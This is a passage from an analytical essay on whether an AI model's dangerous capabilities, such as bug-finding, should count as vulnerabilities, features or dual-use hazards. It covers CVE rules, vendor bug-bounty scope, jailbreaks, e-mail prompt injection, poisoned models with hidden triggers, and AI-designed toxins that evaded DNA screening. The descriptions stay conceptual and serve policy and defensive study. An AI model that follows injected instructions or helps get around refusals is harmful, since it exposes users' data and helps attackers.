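NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. It is writing about attacks on models, not dangerous capabilities, but the same questions apply to the bug-finder. The answer to the first is no, because the bug-finder has not failed at its function, but the second is harder to answer. NVIDIA objects that an entry for a model would only restate something true of all models. That is a fair point about memorization but not about bug-finding, which one model may do very well and another hardly at all. Even so, it is hard to see whom the entry would help. A company that uses the model to check its own code wants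 it to find bugs. A hospital that never bought the model cannot change it, and needs to know about the bugs in its booking system.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has deliberately poisoned by slipping malicious samples into the training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever it meets a hidden trigger. It calls this a gray area and accepts that a CVE number may be worthwhile, because the poisoned model is a distinct file that people can identify and track. It adds that checking where data and files came from would often work better. The exception fits the CVE Program's rule on products that someone has modified to become malicious. NVIDIA therefore doesn't object to numbering model files as such. The exception leaves out the bug-finder because nobody sabotaged it.

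The comparison with a database has limits. Someone decides what goes into a database. If a public library's catalogue search exposed patients' medical records, an engineer would fix the search form and also ask why the library's database contained those records. People who object to a model's knowledge of pathogens are likewise asking why the model has it. Developers also build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse, so it is odd to blame the application when a refusal fails. With an open-weight model, a criminal may have written the application. Advice to monitor queries is then useless, because only the criminal could follow it.

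NVIDIA also gives only part of the CVE definition. It mentions harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability but omits the violation of a security policy, the part that best supports counting a jailbreak as a vulnerability. NVIDIA sells AI products, and CVE entries against models could make customers warier of those products. But it also makes frameworks, so its proposal would still allow CVE entries against its own software.

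### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Companies that receive reports of security problems have to decide which ones to accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the published policies of 264 AI vendors, which they took from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They found that 96 of the vendors had no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability. They collected policies from the other 168 and found that only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. From those 48 they extracted 140 mentions of particular problems and noted whether the vendor would accept a report. The counts for some of the main types were as follows:

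| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors reliably accept reports that somebody can read data or do things without permission. They mostly reject reports of jailbreaks and false statements, and they are divided on harmful output. These counts are small, and the eleven mentions of jailbreaking are enough to show which way vendors lean but too few to estimate a rate for the industry.

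Prompt injection and jailbreaking both involve getting a model to do something it should not. In a typical prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an e-mail, the victim's AI assistant reads the e-mail, and the victim loses data. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, and the forbidden answer appears on the user's own screen.

Piao and colleagues also collected the vendors' reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight vendors said the problem had no demonstrable impact, and seven said it was expected behaviour for a model. Skyscanner, a travel company, described some issues as acceptable behaviour from a language model. Five vendors complained that researchers could not reproduce the problem reliably, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch it directly.

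Only the seven who cited expected behaviour were clearly saying that the model works as intended. A vendor that excludes a problem because it has no patch may well agree that something is wrong. The reasons about reproducibility and patching mostly concern running a reward programme, in which someone has to confirm each report, decide its value and send it to an engineer who can act on it.

Most of the 264 vendors had taken no position. Piao and colleagues classified 46 as clarifying how to report AI problems and 115 as having policies that are silent about them. The remaining 103 either refused such reports or had no channel for any report. But a silent policy does not amount to refusal. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

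In the vendors' defence, Piao and colleagues compare them to the maker of a spell-checker, whom nobody expects to stop it from improving the grammar of an abusive letter. On this reading, the new thing about AI is that people expect the product to prevent harm. Their other, less flattering reading is that companies are selling products that they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. The policies don't show which reading is right, since they record what companies are willing to handle and pay for.

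Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 public AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably contains too many newsworthy failures and too few quiet security breaches. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through separate safety channels, but they do not argue that vendors should treat them as vulnerabilities.

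### Features that people can abuse

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities from abuse risks. A security vulnerability is a loophole that somebody has found and Google has to close. An abuse risk arises when somebody uses a feature in an unexpected way and causes unexpected damage. Google explains that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", so the company should often keep the feature and add protection against large-scale misuse.

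One of Google's examples is an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. Customers like this feature, but a spammer could use it to look up millions of contacts and build a database of the app's users. Google's answer is to keep the feature and set a quota on lookups. A researcher who reports the problem is therefore reporting a missing quota.

The same approach would keep the bug-finder's skill and add an identity check, or monitoring for customers who scan other people's systems. It works less well for biology. A quota stops the spammer because spamming takes many lookups, but a person trying to grow a dangerous virus might need only a few good answers. The safeguard then has to catch nearly every attempt, which is much harder than slowing someone down.

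Google's abuse rules excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and pointed to a dedicated channel for content problems. They also excluded help with harmful things that people could already do with other tools. In October 2025 Google moved its AI reports into a new programme with rewards of up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The new programme still excluded jailbreaks. Google said a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems because its main purpose is to bring in reports of security and abuse issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking people to still report jailbreaks, through the feedback function in each product.

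A separate reporting channel makes some practical sense. Reports of content problems should include the model and the context, as SecurityWeek notes, and the remedy may be retraining. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that ordinary bug reports go to software engineers and AI reports go to data scientists. They also record two other reasons from Google, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

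Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the bug bounty policy it posted in May 2026. The programme pays for vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which researchers should report to a different address. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run commands on a user's computer. The policy treats this as a feature, but counts bypassing the prompt that asks the user's permission to run a command as a vulnerability. If the user switches on a mode that accepts all edits automatically, and other software then runs one of the edited files, Anthropic holds the user responsible.

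The permission window and a trained refusal are both meant to stop the software from doing something it is able to do. They are probably treated differently because an engineer can specify exactly when the window must appear and correct the code if it does not, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for when a model will refuse.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* does not count a manipulated answer as an in-scope vulnerability if it reaches only the attacker. It rates the problem as more severe if other users see the answer or if the answer affects decisions about them.

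This rule is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities because it assumes that the people at risk are users of the product. It is sensible when a user tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem. But it would treat advice on growing a pathogen the same way, since that also appears only in the attacker's session, even though it may endanger people who have never opened the chatbot.

The software company Red Hat calls a weakness in an AI system a security vulnerability if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates these vulnerabilities low, moderate, important or critical. If unexpected behaviour does no such damage and falls outside the intent and scope in the model card, Red Hat classifies it as an "AI safety" issue rather than a security vulnerability.

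That description of a safety issue is almost identical to the definition of a flaw from Cattell and colleagues, and Red Hat uses the word "flaws" for such behaviour. OpenAI likewise calls jailbreaks "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the passage that excludes them from its CVE policy. Both companies are saying that the security team should not handle these problems, not that nothing is wrong, and this is compatible with much of the flaw view. The disagreement is about skills that a developer expects and describes in the model card. Under Red Hat's scheme, a coding model's documented ability to write exploits is neither a security vulnerability nor a safety issue.

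### Repairing DNA screening instead of the design tools

Microsoft researchers and their partners dealt with a dangerous use of AI in biology by repairing DNA screening software rather than the AI. Laboratories can order DNA from companies that synthesize it. Before shipping an order, these companies use screening software to compare it with known sequences of concern, typically from toxins and pathogens.

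In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann set out to learn whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat DNA screening. Biologists use these tools, many of which are open source, to look for new medicines. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the process to paraphrasing a sentence, because the tools change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve what it does. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team made about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* says that in an early test of two companies' screening, up to 100% of the designs based on one toxin got through.

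The team handled this as a software company would handle an unknown security hole, telling only the people who could fix it. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they worked discreetly for ten months on a patch for the screening software. The patch then went to DNA synthesis companies around the world. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* that October.

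The patch greatly improved the software, which then missed about 3% of the variants, according to Science News. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report the improvement for designs more likely to work like the original protein, so the share missed among all the designs may be higher. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the designs would have been dangerous.

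Some of the same researchers later tested four patched screening tools under harder conditions (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They found that two performed well without further changes, and that upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software. They warn that better design tools could make screening that compares sequences with known ones ineffective. Software that instead predicts what a sequence does is not ready for use.

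NVIDIA's approach works well here. The screening software was an identifiable product, it failed at its intended task, and its suppliers could update it. Changing the design tools would have achieved less, because nobody can recall open-source software from every computer that has a copy. A patched screening tool can also catch a dangerous order regardless of which program produced the design. Wittmann had another reason for wanting a repair: to avoid a hasty reaction that kept people from using the design tools for good.

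The repair still has gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer can make DNA without ordering it, and so avoid both the screening and the customer checks. The review recommends also checking users' prompts and the designs that AI tools produce, which would put part of the remedy back at the model. The patch has also had little testing against real attacks. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that close to nobody has tried to order malicious proteins.

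The case also depended on a checkpoint between the design and the finished product. If a model explains why a virus culture failed to grow, the advice goes straight to the person growing it, and there may be no supplier in between with software to patch. This kind of fix is even harder for persuasion, because the target of a manipulative message is its reader.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

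If the capability is a feature, the obvious candidate for the vulnerability is the jailbreak that lets the wrong person use it. Using a jailbreak breaks the supplier's policy, but the CVE Program advises against counting the bypass of imperfect detection as a vulnerability. That advice covers most classifiers, and arguably refusal training too.

A stranger may therefore obtain a working exploit without anyone recording a vulnerability in the model or its safeguards. NVIDIA would blame the application, but if the application's only fault is an imperfect filter, the same advice applies to the application.

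The advice makes an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62002* (2025) records a way to avoid detection by a product that is supposed to contain ransomware, so CNAs do sometimes number a bypass. Under the rules on flooding attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, an attack is not normally a vulnerability, but a supplier's failure to use common defences against it may be. By analogy, a CNA might decline to number each new jailbreak but still number a product that came without any of the usual safeguards.

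Suppliers' own policies can also leave flaws without CVE numbers. OpenAI generally does not reserve them for problems on its servers, so even a coding error that switched off a classifier there would probably not get one.

The advice on imperfect detection is reasonable. Without it, a spam filter would need a new entry for every message it missed, and customers reading the list would learn only that filters miss things. Jailbreaks can be just as numerous, since changing a few words may produce another one.

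Still, a problem can need repair even if it has no entry. DNA-screening software is also a form of imperfect detection. A CNA that followed the advice strictly might have declined to assign a number to the software's failure to catch redesigned toxins, unless it judged the old method fundamentally ineffective against them. But the researchers had found a serious problem, and the suppliers were right to issue a patch.

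Jailbreaks also vary in scope. Some produce a single bad answer and never work again, like a spam message that the filter missed. A *universal* jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden questions, is much closer to a fundamentally ineffective safeguard. It seems fair to call that a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, even if no CNA gives it a CVE number.

Defenders of the current rules can reply that the CVE list does not have to cover every flaw. Companies can pay for reports of serious jailbreaks through separate bounties, and some already have. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) describes a programme in which Anthropic gave invited researchers access to an unreleased safety system. The programme accepted only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs. A one-off trick that made the model reveal a credit card number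 would not qualify. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later programme, run with HackerOne, a firm that hosts bug bounties, to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company had not yet deployed publicly.

These conditions deal with several of the vendors' objections in the study by Piao and colleagues. Researchers can reproduce a repeatable jailbreak, and one that works on many questions has a clearer impact. If researchers find the jailbreak before release, the developer can still strengthen the classifier. Severity scales can help sort reports by how much harm a jailbreak allows, and the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale does this for jailbreaks that give access to hacking help.

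The reply holds for the developer, but a bounty does not do everything a CVE entry does. Developers decide which bounties to offer, and Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that would take AI reports only through an alternative channel with no reward. A bounty report also goes to the developer, whereas a CVE entry is public. This difference may matter little to an ordinary user of a hosted model, because the developer can improve the safeguards for everyone at once. It matters more to a company whose own product relies on the model's refusals, since the company may need to add a filter until the developer has a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can use the report to improve the next version, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it with the jailbreak.

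## The view that a dangerous capability is a dual-use property

People who call a dangerous capability dual-use think governments can regulate it without first looking for a fault in the model or around it. Governments license the export of precision machine tools and inspect laboratories that keep anthrax, without claiming that anything is wrong with the tool or the microbe. On this view, governments could handle a model that finds software bugs in much the same way.

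### Where the idea comes from

The term "dual-use" is most established in export control. EU law applies it to goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. One example is the triggered spark gap, a very fast electrical switch. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also detonate a nuclear bomb. In 2003 Asher Karni, a dealer in Cape Town, ordered 200 of these switches from the United States. The switches were ordinary, but a hospital needs only a few, and American investigators traced the order to a buyer in Pakistan. Officials who license such exports consider the buyer, the quantity and the intended use as well as the item itself.

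In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added systems for creating and delivering "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers protested that the new rules would also cover their testing tools and the bug details they sent to colleagues abroad. The same technical file could be a weapon or a bug report, so the members had to write its purpose into the rule, and in 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

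In the life sciences, "dual use" means that research can be used for good or harm, whether or not an army is involved. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated. Other scientists worried that the same method might work on smallpox. US advisers later defined "dual use research of concern" as research whose results others could reasonably be expected to misapply directly in ways that threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. A 2012 US policy made the definition workable by requiring a review of any project that used one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects, such as making a disease spread more easily.

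In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid (2007) explain why dual-use research poses a dilemma for a researcher with good intentions. The harm would come from someone else, who might steal a pathogen or read the published method. Stopping the research gives up its benefits, but continuing it may help that person do harm. AI developers are in a similar position, although those that run their own models can monitor what customers do with them, while scientists cannot monitor what readers do with a published method.

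John Forge (2010), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, thought that something should not count as dual-use merely because it could be misused. His provisional definition covers knowledge, technologies and artefacts whose main purpose is not weapons development. Such an item is dual-use if there is a sufficiently high risk that somebody will use it to design or make a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will end up in an improvised one. Judging this means asking whether anyone is able and willing to do so. Ammonium nitrate might therefore be dual-use in a country where bombers are buying fertilizer but not in another. A bug-finding model qualifies if an exploit counts as a weapon. A persuasive message hardly counts as one, so calling persuasion dual-use requires a looser sense of the term.

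### Whether safety is a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) present the best-known version of this view for AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on who is using it and in what setting. A model usually does not have this information, so it cannot reliably tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

The clearest example given for this view is phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The e-mail may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse to write phishing e-mails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write e-mails in general. The criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, because a marketing department might make the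 same request.

They make a similar argument about biology. Information on pathogens is already on the internet, they say, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions that come up are about synthetic biology in general, so the only way to guarantee that a model never helps a bioterrorist is for it to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

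On disinformation, they note that a model that never wrote a false sentence could still be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research which found that true but misleading information did 50 times as much as false information to increase vaccine hesitancy.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences include e-mail scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well on messages written by people. NVIDIA similarly advises fixing the application, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason: the model lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. They admit that the burden of outside defences falls largely on people who did not build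 the model.

Developers can supply some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that use information from a user's other conversations, and says the model refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that look more dangerous. OpenAI calls these "dual use risks" in the model's safety overview. Such a system still has no access to the web page behind a phishing link, but it has more information about the user than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed. They did allow for something like this when they wrote that it is easier to judge an account after hundreds of queries than to judge one query as it arrives.

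A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule. It argues that a safeguard sometimes belongs in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, so people have to decide case by case. That is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

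### Capabilities that favour attackers

A more serious objection is that some capabilities help attackers so much more than anyone else that context hardly matters. A developer that cannot tell good users from bad ones can still compare the results of answering everyone with those of refusing everyone.

Let *p* be the share of people asking a certain question who mean harm. Let *H* be the harm prevented by refusing one of them, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing one honest person. Refusing everyone does more good than harm if

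*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 people who ask for an urgent-sounding e-mail is a criminal, and that refusing a criminal prevents 50 times as much harm as the benefit *B* that an honest person loses when refused. Refusing everyone would then prevent an average of 0.05 *B* of harm per request but lose nearly *B* in benefit, so the model should write the e-mails. Now suppose that only one in 100,000 people who ask how to make a virus spread more easily means harm, but that refusing that person prevents a million times as much harm as the benefit *B* that an honest person loses. Refusing everyone would then prevent an average of 10 *B* of harm per request and lose nearly *B* in benefit, so the model should refuse, even though almost everyone who asks is honest.

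Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning in a footnote about nude images. They had listed sexual images made without a person's consent as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example because a model has no way to determine whether the person consented. They still consider refusing to make any nude images a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any e-mails, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences.

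So it is possible to make a sensible safety decision without knowing the context. But the calculation covers one request, and a capability serves many. Students and vaccine researchers also need to know why a virus culture failed to grow. A rule that is right for the question about spreading a virus could be wrong for theirs, even if the model uses the same knowledge to answer both. *H* is also smaller if the person could easily get the answer elsewhere.

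*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, for why AI favours attackers in cybersecurity. He reasons that automated tools are good at tasks with a clear signal of success. Attacks have one, because an exploit either works or does not, but defence often lacks one. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access as effectively as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

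Chismon's argument is a good reason to expect more attacks, but the imbalance he describes comes largely from the defenders' circumstances. The attacker and the hospital may be using the same model, but the hospital gets less out of it because it has patients to look after and cannot let software experiment on its network. A software company that can try out a patch on spare machines is less constrained, and Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026. These differences fit the claim that the effects of a capability depend on who has it. Similarly, the NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably won't change what they want.

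The objection therefore holds for a small group of requests, mostly in biology, where the possible harm is enormous and few people have a good reason to ask. It applies poorly to bug-finding, which defenders also need and use heavily.

### Whether artefacts are neutral

"Dual-use" can sound like a claim that tools are neutral and only people are good or bad, which philosophers dispute. Joseph Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, defends the claim, arguing that values belong to people and that nobody can find them by examining an artefact. Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gave the counterexample of the low bridges over the parkways on Long Island, New York. Buses could not pass under them, and Winner wrote that their builder, Robert Moses, wanted to keep out poor and Black people, who often travelled by bus. Later scholars have challenged the story about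 Moses's motives, but a bridge too low for buses keeps bus passengers out whatever its builder wanted. Boaz Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, adds that artefacts last a long time, so the values built into them can still affect people after the designers have gone.

The dual-use view does not depend much on Pitt being right. A developer makes some uses of a model easier than others when it chooses the training data, decides which skills to improve and trains the model to refuse some requests. A person can accept this, blame the developer for choosing badly, and still think that the resulting capability has both good and harmful uses. Similarly, licensing officials can ask who wants to buy 200 spark gaps without first deciding whether a spark gap is morally neutral.

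### Lists of hazards

People who hold the dual-use view need a different kind of list from MITRE's, one that records how dangerous something is and how to handle it. Chemists and biologists have kept such lists for decades.

Chemical suppliers in many countries follow the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System, which sorts substances into hazard classes such as explosives, flammable liquids and acute poisons. Most classes are graded into categories, which determine the wording and symbols on the label. The category of a swallowed poison depends on the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Category 1 covers doses of up to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and category 4 covers doses between 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. Suppliers commonly classify ammonium nitrate as an oxidizing solid because it makes fires burn more fiercely. A sack of it can carry a hazard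 label even though the courts in both bombing cases refused to hold the manufacturers liable for a defective product.

The US biosafety manual describes four levels for laboratory work, each with its own requirements for rooms, equipment and training. Students can handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench at level 1, while scientists who study the Ebola virus work at level 4, often in sealed suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the task as well as the organism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed laboratories to run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but required level 3 for growing the virus.

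The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. A laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the government, and its staff must pass an FBI security check. The most dangerous agents, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, are in a group with stricter rules called Tier 1. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, and so is a weakened anthrax strain that vets use as a vaccine.

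AI developers borrowed from these schemes. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on biosafety levels, so that a more capable model would need stronger protection. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the general method, in which an assessor measures what a model can do and a result above an agreed threshold triggers a specific action. Its example is a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, which an assessor might judge an unacceptable risk.

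Capabilities are harder to grade than chemicals. A poison's lethal dose does not depend on the tester's skill, but a model's score may rise if testers give it more time or better instructions. A low score can therefore result from how the model was tested, even if it has the capability. Capability thresholds also contain words such as "hardened" (well defended), which two competent testers can apply differently, whereas chemical thresholds are numbers.

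### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the British test

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which use flaws nobody has yet reported, of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets.

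OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

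OpenAI did not describe any of this as a defect. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. Like a biosafety level, the rating set the conditions for handling the model.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to avoid looking too hard for offensive capabilities, because a developer that found them would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that could be used for attacks. They recommended leaving such tests to outsiders. OpenAI, however, looked for these capabilities, published what it found and released the model with restrictions. Outsiders also tested the model.

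One of them was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a trial on Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* (a simulated network that a model has to break into). The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers deliberately left a weak route for models to find in AISI's earlier ranges, but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

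GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429; an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. No human helped any of the models.

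The conditions differed from a real attack in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions on public sale.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials.
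- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.

Switching off the safeguards is the right way to assess a hazard, though it would be unfair in a test of the product. Chemists also measure how toxic a substance is outside its childproof bottle. The setup mistake is a bigger problem because it leaves it unclear how well the models would have done from outside the network.

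AISI said its results supported the Critical rating. The security-testing company Irregular had been more cautious about the older model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On small separate tasks, the model always succeeded at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it evaded detection only 52% of the time. AISI's and Irregular's findings are compatible, because nobody was monitoring the British network and "hardened" can mean different things. They show that a model's grade can depend on the target the tester chooses.

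### Where existing schemes put dangerous capabilities

There is no shortage of places to file a dangerous capability. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, count at least 74 classifications of AI risk, and their own has a single category for "Security and Misuse". Six widely used schemes were made for different readers:

- The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from many published classifications into one database, which by Galdon Clavell and colleagues' account holds more than 1,700.
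- MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes the methods of real attackers, for people who defend networks.
- ATLAS, also from MITRE, does the same for attacks on AI systems.
- NIST AI 100-2 is a US government guide to the terminology of attacks on machine learning.
- The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.
- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

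| Scheme | Where a dangerous capability appears | What the scheme treats as the problem |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | In two places: under malicious actors, with cyberattacks and weapons, and under AI system safety, failures and limitations, as "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" | The user in one place, the system in the other |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Under "Obtain Capabilities", where artificial intelligence has an entry beside malware and exploits | An attacker who acquires a useful resource |
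| MITRE ATLAS | Mainly through attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks | An attack on the AI system |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025 edition) | Under "misuse enablement", one of the attacker's possible objectives | Getting around restrictions that the system's owner has set |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Under malicious use, separately from malfunctions | What people do with the model |
| EU Code of Practice | In a list of model capabilities that are sources of systemic risk, separate from a list of propensities | The capability itself, as a source of danger |

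The MIT repository's description of its second category explains why it lists dangerous capabilities under two categories. According to that description, dangerous capabilities may lead to mass harm through malicious people, a system that pursues the wrong goals, or a failure. This describes a hazard well, but the word "failures" in the heading is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the capability itself is a failure.

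Since its first edition, the International AI Safety Report has kept the same broad division of risks, which the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* summarizes as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This division fits the feature view. NIST's category gives some support to counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, but it refers to the act of getting past a restriction, not the capability being restricted.

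Of the six, the EU code is the closest to a hazard list. For example, it lists offensive cyber capabilities without attributing them to a developer's mistake. It requires developers to define tiers of risk and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do.

None of these schemes treats a capability as a coding error to be fixed. This is weak evidence against the flaw view, since only some of them were designed to record product faults. But it shows that people who need to track dangerous capabilities can do so without a CWE entry.

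### Whether "dual-use" decides anything

Nearly everything is dual-use. Burglars can use screwdrivers, poisoners can use what they learn in a chemistry course, and fraudsters can use e-mail. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the answer to whether a model can be misused is always yes. If so, a developer cannot use the label to decide which capabilities to restrict. A company selling something exceptionally dangerous can also use the label as an excuse, since it can truthfully say that kitchen knives are dual-use too.

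Toxicologists have the same difficulty with the word "poison", which can apply to table salt as well as sodium cyanide. About 3,000 milligrams of salt per kilogram of body weight will kill half of a group of rats, compared with less than 10 for cyanide. The chemical labelling system therefore puts cyanide near the top of its scale and salt in the mildest category, which many countries do not use. Forge's definition of dual use also depends on degree, because it requires the risk to be "sufficiently high". The US policy on research of concern was similarly selective and covered only a few pathogens and a few effects.

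Grading helps distinguish dual-use models that need tighter controls from those that don't. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, and released Astra with tighter limits. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four grades. A model that can only write marketing emails is also dual-use, but nobody needs to control access to it.

The grades still depend on someone's judgement of how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defence makes a target "hardened", and a developer that grades its own model has a commercial interest in the answer. A grade also measures only the danger, although the model best at breaking into networks may be the one defenders most want. Export officials deal with this by considering the buyer as well as the list. They let a hospital buy the spark gaps it needs but require a dealer who wants 200 to explain why. OpenAI did something similar with Astra,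 giving its advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

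## Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed and the useful part kept

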